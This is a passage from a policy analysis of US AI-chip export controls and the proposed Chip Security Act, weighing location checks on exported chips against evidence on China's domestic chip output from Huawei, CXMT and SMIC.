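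Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026) reports that Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. He said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government would have to work together. Nvidia had already said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to countries of concern and in what quantities, as quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. It also said it would support legislation to authorize the remote-access rule, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes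 with new strict guidelines attached*.

The new requirement undercuts the claim that location checks are infeasible. It also suggests that Nvidia expects most foreign neoclouds to tolerate them, although this evidence is weaker than it looks. Nvidia acted under intense pressure from Congress, and its customers may accept the software only because they can't get comparable chips elsewhere. Nvidia also hasn't disclosed what happens to a neocloud that refuses.

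Fleet Intelligence also blurs the distinctions that Reber and Flynn drew. Reber defended software that customers choose to run, but a foreign neocloud can now avoid this software only by not buying the chips. Flynn defended tracking done for commercial reasons, but Nvidia says it is requiring the tool in order to support BIS audits. A neocloud in Kuala Lumpur that distrusts Washington has little reason to feel safer just because the demand came from Nvidia. If the argument about trust is right, Nvidia has already lost some of these customers' trust, and the Chip Security Act would do less additional damage. The Act could still matter to universities and ministries that buy chips directly, and to AMD's customers.

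Nvidia's new policy doesn't affect the argument about lost access, since a company that can't buy the chip never faces the location check. It doesn't weaken the objections to kill switches either. The security worry now applies to Fleet Intelligence itself, and a serious flaw there could affect many data centres at once.

### What would have to be true

For bans on chip sales to speed up China's move to its own chips, these things would have to hold:

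- Without the bans, Chinese companies would have bought many more US chips, and Beijing would have let them.
- Chinese chipmakers could turn the extra orders into more or better chips, which means that a shortage of customers was holding them back at least as much as a shortage of tools and memory.
- The gains from those orders exceed whatever the controls on chipmaking equipment take away.

The case against a security mandate needs different facts:

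- A significant number of buyers outside China would accept a US chip without the location check but refuse the same chip with it.
- Huawei or another Chinese company can deliver enough chips to those buyers, at a price and quality they can live with.
- The mandate causes distrust beyond what licensing, Fleet Intelligence and general suspicion of Washington already cause.
- The mandate loses more buyers than it keeps by making US officials willing to approve sales that they would otherwise refuse.

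## The case that mandates add little pressure or keep buyers

Some defenders of controls answer the chip industry by arguing that Beijing decided long ago to replace American chips and is doing so as fast as its factories allow, so American conditions on chip sales can do little to speed it up. Others argue that location checks help US companies keep customers outside China, because a regulator that can't see where chips end up has to block all sales to countries it has doubts about.

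### Chinese policy before the chip bans

In 2014 the Chinese government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to put state money into Chinese chip companies. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set self-sufficiency goals for the chip industry. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, China has spent more than $150 billion building up the industry since 2014.

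Orders to buy domestic technology came later. Gregory Allen's *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) describes the "3-5-2" policy of 2019, under which the Communist Party's Central Office ordered all government agencies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. They were to replace 30% in the first year, 50% in the second and 20% in the third, which gave the policy its name. In 2020, according to the Washington Examiner, Xi Jinping personally told government and industry to pursue "import substitution".

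Huawei was well placed to benefit because it had a competitive design and customers under orders to buy Chinese. Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 AI chip in mid-2019. TSMC made the chip on its 7-nanometre process (lower numbers mean newer processes that fit more circuitry into the same area). Nvidia didn't sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020. That year, the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, leaving Huawei with nobody to make enough chips to meet demand.

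These programmes all came before the October 2022 controls and the Chip Security Act, so neither can have caused them. But the orders of 2019 and 2020 don't show that China acted without American provocation, because they may partly have been a reaction to Washington's April 2018 ban on US companies supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Only the fund and Made in China 2025 clearly came before that ban.

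### Why factories might set the pace

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council, bases his argument more on manufacturing than on this history. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, he says that American and allied controls on chipmaking tools have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 7 nanometres, a process Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Even on generous assumptions, he expected Huawei to produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

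Foreign chipmaking tools are hard for China to replace. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) says tools make up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory. He says a factory using only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. But China could still buy many older foreign machines. It bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography scanners in 2024, up from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022, and McGuire expected its output of AI chips to grow as a result. On this account, US policy affects the pace of indigenization through the tools it lets China buy.

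A shortage of factories in China would make conditions on American chips matter little. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power and domestic makers can supply 30. If Nvidia may sell 40, domestic makers still sell all 30, and 30 units of demand go unmet. If Washington bans Nvidia's sales, domestic makers still sell 30, and the shortage grows to 70. But if domestic capacity were 80 and buyers preferred Nvidia, the same ban would raise domestic sales from 60 to 80. The argument therefore holds only while domestic makers can sell everything they produce even with Nvidia in the market. Even then, a worse shortage might let Huawei charge more and spend the extra money on expansion.

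McGuire also thinks the shortage left Chinese companies needing chips so badly that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better ones. Beijing's later restrictions on the much faster H200 make that harder to believe. They fit better with the simpler explanation that Chinese officials want to keep the market for domestic chips, even if this somewhat hurts Chinese AI companies.

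The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thinks selling China more chips would not persuade it to slow its move to domestic chips. CNAS (2025) points out that a chip is a one-off purchase, unlike electricity from a utility that can cut off supply or raise its price. A Chinese company that owns Nvidia chips can gradually put domestic software on them and later move that software to domestic hardware. In a letter to the Wall Street Journal, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) made a similar point about stockpiling, noting that Chinese companies bought what Nvidia could sell them in 2022 and 2023, before Washington closed the loophole that allowed the sales, and Beijing's policy stayed the same.

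Allen thinks that if the United States offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep paying its own shipyards, because it could never trust the offer to last. He also cites solar cells and electric cars, where China built world-leading industries without any US export controls. Tesla even helped by building a factory in Shanghai that now gets more than 95% of its parts locally. These cases show that China doesn't need export controls as a reason to build its own industries, but not whether controls make it do so faster.

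Allen's evidence on speed comes from a 2024 review by Bernstein Research, an equity research firm, which found that China would probably beat its Made in China 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that progress depends mostly on how difficult each part of the industry is and on its market, and that China has not advanced fastest where US controls are tightest. But Washington chose to control advanced tools partly because they are hard to copy. Nobody knows how slow China's progress on those tools would have been without the controls, so the controls could have sped it up somewhat even though it is still slow.

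### Fear of controls that don't exist yet

The best evidence against this view comes from Allen's own testimony. He says the ZTE ban made a "massive impression" on Chinese leaders, who treated it as a turning point. In 2019 Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory-chip maker, began removing American technology from its production to prepare for possible US export controls, though no significant ones applied to it at the time. The project took up more than 800 full-time staff at the company and its suppliers and led to new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

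A location check could have a similar effect, since much of the worry about it concerns what Washington might demand next. Others see the same effect from the larger export controls. *Back to the Future*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, says the Biden administration's change of approach in October 2022 "turbocharged" China's self-reliance drive. Charles Wessner told Congress that controls may in some cases speed up the development of domestic alternatives, and pointed to China's progress in chipmaking equipment and materials.

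Allen replies that wanting to replace American technology is different from managing to do it. He accepts that controls made Chinese companies and officials want domestic tools more. But controls also stopped Chinese toolmakers from legally buying American components and expertise, and they set back China's production of the type of memory YMTC makes, perhaps only temporarily.

This reply is more convincing for the next two years than for the next ten. Chinese toolmakers need customers who will test their machines and report problems, and YMTC's 800 people were doing that kind of work. If tools are what holds China back, a stronger desire for independence could eventually raise output by improving them. Still, Chinese companies have already seen the ZTE ban, Huawei's loss of TSMC and several rounds of chip controls, and a location check seems unlikely to frighten them much more than those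 did.

### Location checks instead of refusals

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a US advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that officials who can't track chips have two bad options. They can block shipments to regions where smuggling is likely, which pushes buyers there to look at Chinese alternatives, or they can approve the shipments and let many chips reach China. A companion page, *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. If officials could tell which chips had stayed where they were shipped, they could approve more sales without accepting diversion on that scale.

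Chips can be moved after they are sold, so vetting the buyer beforehand isn't enough to keep them out of China. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, allegedly used chips that had been installed in data centres in other countries, passed an inspection there, and were then dismantled and shipped to China. GeoComply sells location technology, and its co-author, the American Security Fund, campaigns for American technological superiority, so both have reasons to favour a mandate. They note that the US Treasury already recommends that online financial companies use geolocation data to keep out users in sanctioned countries. This comparison suggests that location checks are practical, but those companies' customers, unlike chip buyers, aren't being asked to rely on foreign hardware for years.

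The bill's lead sponsors made the same commercial promise in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 20 March 2026, writing that new methods to counter diversion would "open new markets" for American companies (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026).

O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They suggest that if regulators could reliably monitor how chips are used, they might have less need to keep them from rival countries. But they say undoing existing controls might require extremely high confidence, and governments would probably still want several layers of defence. They are more hopeful that hardware mechanisms could help avoid new controls on other countries, mainly those that are neither adversaries nor close allies of the United States.

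A mandate can keep more buyers than it loses if US officials would otherwise deny many of them chips. Suppose 100 companies in Thailand want chips, and officials approve only 50 because they can't check where the chips go. Suppose also that officials would approve 80% of the companies that accept location checks. If 20 companies reject the checks, officials approve 64 of the remaining 80, which is 14 more than without the mandate. If 40 reject them, officials approve 48, which is two fewer. The mandate therefore adds buyers if fewer than 37.5% of companies reject the checks, assuming those companies are otherwise like the rest. If many of them were planning to smuggle chips, losing them would serve part of the mandate's purpose.

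In a country where officials already approve nearly every sale, mandatory verification can add almost no sales, and it loses one each time an honest buyer refuses it. A mandate that applies everywhere would therefore have to win enough sales in places like Thailand to make up for any it loses in places like Japan. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promises that verification will deliver both security and competitiveness, but it doesn't estimate how many sales would be won or lost.

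It also says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the June 2026 text does not, and a cautious foreign buyer's lawyers would notice.

### A chip in the right place with the wrong user

Joseph Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, shares O'Grady's objection that a chip's location is weak evidence of who controls it. The problem has since become more pressing. Chinese companies had used the Southeast Asian countries covered by November's restrictions to get computing power for training AI models, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If Washington is worried that Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia, proof that the chips are still there won't address that concern.

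Supporters can answer that location checks only have to address smuggling, because other rules, such as the remote-access rule, can address renting. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that location checks would let BIS focus its limited staff on smuggling. Cotton and his co-author concede in their letter that no tool is foolproof.

That answer supports the checks as a way to catch smugglers, but it weakens the claim that they would replace licence refusals. Officials who have two reasons to refuse a licence may keep refusing after one reason disappears. The June 2026 text does not require Commerce to approve more sales in return for verification, and the Congressional Budget Office expects more denials. The promised new markets would open only if Commerce chose to loosen its licensing once the checks worked.

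### Where the two arguments disagree

If McGuire is right about factories, a location check would barely affect the switch to Chinese chips inside China. Nvidia had already stopped shipping H200s there by November 2026, so the check would put few legal sales at risk. A successful check would cut off smuggled chips, but Chinese chipmakers that already sell everything they produce couldn't replace them, so Chinese companies would mostly have less computing power.

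The Center for AI Safety Action Fund takes a different view of bans, writing that each restriction "accelerates China's efforts to build indigenous capacity", which is close to Jensen Huang's position. It wants location checks partly because it accepts that broad restrictions help Chinese suppliers. Someone who accepts McGuire's argument would doubt that this effect is large, at least for now.

The same shortage limits how much location checks can do to keep foreign buyers from switching to Chinese chips. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that there was no evidence of a large AI data centre outside China owned and run by a Chinese company, and he thought China was unlikely to spare scarce domestic chips for foreign projects. If he is right, a Thai company that can't get Nvidia chips can't easily get Huawei's either. A location check might still allow Nvidia to make the sale, but without the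 check the company would have gone short of chips rather than switched to Huawei. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund agrees that China can't yet meet world demand. Its argument about buyers switching to Chinese chips will matter more if China's production grows enough to leave chips for export.

### What each argument predicts

If manufacturing capacity is what limits China's output of AI chips, output should follow the country's access to chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, with no clear jump when Washington bans a chip or attaches a new condition to sales. Output should slow if the United States and its allies close the gaps in their equipment controls. Beijing would buy only the American chips it needs to cover what domestic makers can't supply, and it would buy fewer as those makers improve, whether or not the chips carry a location check. A sharp rise in Chinese output after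 a chip ban would count against the argument if new tools couldn't explain it.

If location checks keep buyers, Commerce's approvals of sales in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand should increase or come faster once the checks are running. Most buyers there should be willing to accept the checks, and orders for Chinese chips should grow more slowly than in similar countries where Washington refuses licences. If Commerce keeps refusing the same buyers even after their chips pass every check, the checks won't keep those buyers, however well the technology works.

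## Whether export controls have raised China's output of AI chips

After US controls cut off their American suppliers, Chinese companies found more domestic ones, and some did more research. China also makes more AI chips than it did two years ago. But the companies' efforts don't show that the controls raised output, because a company can double its research budget and still lack the memory or factory time to make more chips. The effect on output is also harder to study. Economists can compare Chinese companies that lost American suppliers with similar companies that didn't, but they can't observe how many chips China would have made without the controls.

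### New suppliers and new research

The clearest change is in who supplies Chinese companies. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, used a database of supply relationships to compare 92 Chinese companies on US export control lists with unlisted Chinese companies, from three years before a listing to three years after. Their estimates imply that listed companies took on 49–60% more new Chinese suppliers and ended 70–76% more relationships with American suppliers than they otherwise would have. The listed companies' total number of suppliers hardly changed, so Chinese suppliers seem to have replaced American ones.

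Listed companies gained fewer than three Chinese suppliers a year on average, so these percentages amount to roughly one more supplier per company. The database also counts all suppliers equally, whether they sell cardboard boxes or memory chips. It covers many industries, and its data end in September 2023, less than a year after the first broad chip controls.

Some of the replacement suppliers weren't Chinese. Companies in US-allied countries that supplied the listed firms earned 14–17% more revenue after the listings. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which kept selling chipmaking machines to large Chinese firms for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales. The controls also affected unlisted Chinese companies. American suppliers that lost a listed customer ended 50–75% more relationships with their other Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared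 those customers would pass the goods on to listed firms.

Investors expected Chinese suppliers to gain from US export restrictions. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 conference poster, found that when Washington listed a Chinese company, shares in its Chinese suppliers returned 3.48% more than normal over about three weeks, while shares in its US suppliers returned 2.93% less. But share prices reflect expected profit, which can rise without any increase in output if suppliers charge more for their parts.

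The best evidence that controls increase research comes from an older US rule, which in 2007 restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported the dropped ones, 10,382 in all. By 2013, companies in the restricted group had raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41% relative to the others. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many patents on related technology, although this was a rise from about 0.02 a year per company to about 0.09.

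The increase in research spending is less certain than the increase in patents. When Liu and colleagues matched each company with a very similar one, only the increase in patents remained statistically significant. They also had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax records, so some of the "existing" suppliers may be companies that buyers found only after the rule. The rule also covered many goods besides semiconductors.

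Their data also show that the companies that lost access to restricted goods had 3.4% lower sales and 5.7% less capital than the other group, even though they did more research.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that Chinese companies filed fewer patents after the US government put them on its Entity List, and that other inventors cited those patents less. Exporters need a licence to supply companies on the list. The paper followed about 28,000 Chinese companies with regular patent activity from 2006 to 2021, including 182 that were put on the list. The decline came entirely from listed companies that had previously worked with American inventors, and it was smaller for companies with many patents of their own.

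The two studies differ in what companies lost and how long they had to respond. The 2007 rule cut off goods, and companies had six years to respond before the data end. A listing also disrupted research partnerships, and many of the listings date from 2018 or later, so those companies had at most about three years. Patents may also understate a listed company's research, since it may prefer to keep its work secret. But both studies found more patenting further up the supply chain, one among suppliers of restricted goods and the other in technologies that sanctioned fields draw on. This suggests that a response in AI chips could appear among makers of memory and chipmaking tools as well as at Huawei.

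Controls can also reduce the flow of American knowledge into China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that US applicants filed 12–40% fewer patents in China in restricted fields than in comparable unrestricted ones. This could leave Chinese engineers with less to learn from, or with fewer foreign patents to work around.

Research on the chip industry relies more on cases than on statistics. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argue that controls have accelerated China's efforts to "design out" American technology by buying substitutes and to "design around" it by inventing something that doesn't need it. Their main example is advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one chip. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which sell chipmaking equipment, paid for the study and have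 an interest in looser controls, but the example is a good one, as Huawei's plans show. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* describes a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip that stacks logic on memory. It also says that controls have held China back in the short term and that their long-term effects are less certain.

### What IDC counted in early 2026

Shipments are closer to output than patents are. The market research firm IDC counted AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, and Baptista and Pan reported its figures:

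| | Chips shipped | Share | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | Down 44% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | Up from more than 300,000 |
| All companies | 2,008,000 | 100% | Up about 5% |

The last change is calculated from IDC's separate figures for graphics processors, which fell 26%, and other AI chips, which rose nearly 80%. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, while all other companies combined shipped about 640,000 more. Chinese companies accounted for much of that increase. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. The largest after Huawei were Alibaba's T-Head with 7% of the market, Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%. Together with Huawei, these four had 47%.

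Jensen Huang has said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is zero, which is hard to reconcile with IDC's figure of 34%. He may have meant only new sales of Nvidia's advanced chips that both governments permitted. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, two Blackwell chips that the US bars from China but smugglers bring in. Smuggled chips could raise Nvidia's share in IDC's count without appearing in Nvidia's accounts as sales to China. IDC's total also covers six months, so it could include chips from January even if sales had stopped by June.

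The figures don't show how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. Beijing was limiting imports of Nvidia chips at the same time, so some of Nvidia's decline was China's own choice. The figures also don't show whether Huawei could have sold 572,000 chips with Nvidia competing freely. If it could have, Nvidia's absence raised Huawei's market share but not its output.

### From chips to computing power

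Which Nvidia chips IDC counted matters a great deal, because some are much faster than others. Analysts often convert different chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The H200 counts as one and the H20 as roughly 0.17. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.8 and its newer Ascend 950 as about 0.5.

IDC's market shares don't show whether Nvidia's or Huawei's chips do more of China's AI work, because the computing power each company supplied depends on which models it sold. Nvidia's 678,000 chips supplied about 110,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H20s, and 678,000 if they were all H200s. Huawei's 572,000 chips supplied between 290,000 and 450,000, depending on the mix. So Huawei may have supplied up to four times as much computing power as Nvidia in China, or Nvidia may have supplied more than twice as much as Huawei. Smuggled Blackwells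 would add to Nvidia's total.

Two detailed estimates cover Huawei's total production. In *Huawei's roadmap to 2031*, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, calculated how many chips Huawei could make from each source of memory. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million far more powerful chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

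McGuire's argument about Chinese factories depends on similar figures, which he calculated more simply, by multiplying assumed numbers of chips by the performance listed in each company's published roadmap. His 5% figure for 2025 comes from his high case for Huawei, which assumes twice the production he considered likely. He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increase the number by half in each of the next two years.

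| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Not estimated | 240,000 | About 0.5% in 2026 and 1% in 2028 |

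Epoch AI's later figure for 2025 matches McGuire's high case, not the one he thought likely. The US government's forecast was further off. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but by IDC's count Huawei alone shipped more than 300,000 in the first six months. These underestimates are a reason for caution about citing low estimates of Chinese production as proof that controls work.

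Both estimates compare Huawei with all of Nvidia's production worldwide. This comparison is useful for judging whether Huawei could replace Nvidia abroad, but not for judging whether Chinese output is growing. In McGuire's high case, Huawei's computing power as a percentage of Nvidia's falls by more than half while the number of chips Huawei makes rises fivefold. Growth in the number of chips can also exaggerate growth in computing power. Epoch AI's figures have Huawei making nearly 90% more chips in 2026 than in 2025. If nearly all the 2025 chips were 910Cs, the computing power of Huawei's output rises by only about 40%, because many of the new chips are weaker. The rise is larger if more of the 2025 chips were older 910Bs.

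More bullish forecasts usually depend on factors that peak speed doesn't measure. Huawei plans to double each chip's performance in each of the next two generations and to link up to 8,192 chips into a single system by the end of 2026, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's standard racks. For some work, such as running a trained model, memory speed can matter more than processor speed. Huawei's output in 2028 reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's, instead of 1%, when it is measured by memory bandwidth and only Chinese-made HBM is counted.

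Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and Nvidia's output will presumably have grown by 2030. But it would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, enough to transform the Chinese market and perhaps leave some chips for export.

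Peak speed can also overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. The 910C has about 80% of an H100's peak speed, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60% as well in practice. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Why memory limits production

HBM is hard to make because thousands of tiny connections have to join its stacked dies (thin pieces of silicon). In December 2024 the United States announced controls on sales of HBM to China, and Chinese companies rushed to buy it before the controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million stacks, most of which went to Huawei.

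Much of Huawei's recent production comes from that stockpile and other foreign parts. Its best chip of 2025, the 910C, contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million such dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls. Each 910C needs two, so they would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips, as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

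Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips of 2026 according to the memory they use:

- 750,000 use slower memory of a kind similar to that in phones and laptops, probably from CXMT, China's largest memory maker.
- 430,000 use HBM left over from the stockpile or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 use HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC.
- 80,000 use HBM that smugglers brought in during 2026.

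About a third of the chips, with over 40% of the computing power, therefore depend on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It calls its estimate of smuggling highly speculative, because it infers the amount from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

The largest group in this list came from designing around a control. Huawei couldn't get enough HBM, so it made a version of the Ascend 950 for work that needs less memory bandwidth. This let it ship hundreds of thousands more chips, each with half the bandwidth of the 910C. The HBM control seems to have raised output of this version, but only because Huawei couldn't get the memory for better chips.

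Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make just under one million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, little more than its total from all sources in 2026. The forecast already assumes that CXMT's HBM production capacity will grow from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but only 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. The forecast excludes chips with slower memory, so Huawei's actual output could be considerably higher if it keeps making them.

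Factories are the next constraint. SMIC makes most of Huawei's newer processor dies, and Epoch AI expects it to stay at processes of about 5–7 nanometres until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC can print finer patterns by passing a wafer through older machines several times, but each extra pass takes factory time and increases the chance of error.

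Those errors affect yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, the yield is approximately

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area of the die in mm²)

so large dies fail much more often than small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 mm² with a yield of 70%, which implies about 0.0026 defects per mm². At the same defect rate, a die of 400 mm² would have a yield of 35%, and one of 665 mm² a yield of 18%. SMIC's real yields may be quite different, but those two areas are roughly the sizes of the dies in the Ascend 950 and the 910C. By moving to the smaller die, Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. This is probably why its newer chip is less powerful than the old one.

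Huawei can't make more AI chips by expanding only one part of this chain. McGuire cites a 2025 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies that year but finish only 200,000–300,000 chips, for lack of HBM. Huawei probably finished more than that because it had more HBM than SemiAnalysis thought, but extra dies would still not have raised output without more HBM.

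### Where the money from extra orders goes

Output is *demand-limited* when a company could make more chips but lacks buyers, and *supply-limited* when it sells all it can make. If Huawei's output is demand-limited, a ban on Nvidia's sales can raise it almost immediately. If it is supply-limited, the ban at first raises prices or makes buyers wait longer.

Suppose Huawei can make 1.5 million AI chips a year whatever the price. While Nvidia also sells in China, buyers want 1.5 million Huawei chips at $20,000 each. A ban on Nvidia's sales raises that demand to two million. Huawei can then raise its price until demand falls back to 1.5 million. If that happens at $25,000, Huawei earns an extra $7.5 billion a year, almost all of it profit, without making more chips. If it keeps the price at $20,000, perhaps because Beijing wants cheap chips for Chinese AI companies, it earns nothing extra and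 some buyers have to wait.

Price data would help show which case applies, but Epoch AI found no authoritative price even for Huawei's newest chip and had to assume about $20,000. The shortage of memory strongly suggests that Huawei is supply-limited today, though this depends partly on Nvidia selling so few chips in China. Epoch AI notes that Chinese AI developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. McGuire thought demand in China was growing fast enough to absorb both Huawei's chips and three million Nvidia H200s in a year, which would have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output. If he is wrong, some private buyers would abandon Huawei, and its factories could have idle capacity. Letting Nvidia sell a small number of chips in China would probably not reduce Huawei's output, but unlimited sales might.

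Lost American sales don't all go to Chinese companies. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, modelled a complete break in semiconductor trade between the United States and China. In the model's first year, American companies lost about $77 billion in sales, but companies in mainland China gained only about $9 billion. South Korean companies gained $21 billion, and European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies each gained more than mainland Chinese companies. Long opposes broad controls, so she had no obvious reason to understate the Chinese gain. However, the model covers every kind of chip, and buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives outside the United States and China.

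Supporters of more sales to China can still argue that Huawei's extra $7.5 billion would pay for later capacity, such as new production lines at CXMT. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip, and building a new factory takes far longer, so the effect of a ban in 2025 might not appear until 2027 or 2028. If chip output stayed flat in the year after a ban, that wouldn't show that the ban had no effect.

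How much this matters depends on whether Chinese chipmakers were short of money. Beijing has subsidized the industry heavily for more than a decade, and extra profit helps a company less if it can already get state funds. But profits also come with customers who will reorder, which makes expansion less risky for a memory maker.

Software can improve without any new factory. Epoch AI agrees with the US chip industry that controls could help Huawei improve its software by pushing more AI work onto its chips. If a cluster of Huawei chips does useful work 30% of the time and better software raises that to 40%, the same chips do a third more work. Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage and that Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's.

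### What controls on tools and parts take away

Higher profits can help Chinese chipmakers expand production only if they can still get the necessary equipment. Suppose that China's output of AI chips would grow by 40% a year without US controls on chips or tools. If a chip ban alone added 10 percentage points a year by raising profits, output after three years would be 3.4 times its starting level instead of 2.7 times. If tool controls also subtracted 20 points a year, output would reach only 2.2 times its starting level. Nobody has measured either effect, so the real figures could be larger or smaller. The US has controlled both chips and tools since October 2022, so the first effect alone doesn't show how its policy has changed China's output.

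The tool controls also have gaps, and Chinese companies are buying tools that remain uncontrolled. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits so that SMIC's older process can match the density of a newer one. This requires machines that bond pieces of silicon very precisely, and US controls don't cover most of these machines. Besi, a leading maker of them, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. This fits Whitney and colleagues' argument that controls encourage Chinese companies to try other technical routes. But Huawei doesn't expect to use stacking in an AI chip until 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack more advanced circuits in 2028. Stricter tool controls, such as those in the Match Act, could close some of these gaps.

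Controls on parts and manufacturing have probably reduced Huawei's chip output by far more than its extra orders have raised it so far. Without those controls, Huawei could have TSMC make its processors and buy memory from Samsung. It did both to some extent even under the controls, through intermediaries and stockpiling. Chinese-*designed* AI chips would then almost certainly be more numerous and more powerful. Chinese companies might also have bought more Nvidia chips, but Huawei would have had a much better product to sell against them.

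The effect on chips made entirely from Chinese parts is harder to judge. If Huawei had been able to keep buying Samsung's memory, CXMT would have had much less reason to move into HBM and would have struggled to win customers from a better supplier. The HBM controls gave CXMT a large domestic buyer with few other suppliers. They may therefore have brought forward China's production of HBM, the part it lacks most, while reducing the number of good AI chips Huawei can make in the meantime. If CXMT reaches the 100,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2028, the controls will probably be part of the reason, but CXMT would also have had support from a government that wanted a domestic memory industry anyway.

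## Why China turned against the H20 and then admitted some H200s

When the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited American plans to track exported chips. Within weeks, Beijing was stopping Chinese companies from buying the H20. If fear of tracking caused that block, US companies can lose sales over a security mandate even before it becomes law. If officials mainly wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, they would probably have blocked the H20 anyway, and the episode is weak evidence about buyers in other countries. Beijing's later treatment of the much faster H200 helps distinguish these explanations.

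### From the tracking bill to the H20 block

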